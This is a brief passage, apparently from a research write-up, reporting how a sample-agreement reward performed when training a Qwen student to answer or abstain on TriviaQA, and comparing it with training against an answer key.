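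The reward based on sample agreement worked less well where the student was overconfident. For Qwen on TriviaQA, answers on which 20 to 25 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time, so the reward was too lenient. The student rarely abstained and scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Two earlier runs that required 27 matching samples instead of 20 scored slightly above the student trained with the key, but choosing that threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers. Moonshot's preference data and DeepSeek's human annotations also add information from outside the model, though neither company's description shows how far this corrects any tendency the model has to accept its own mistakes.
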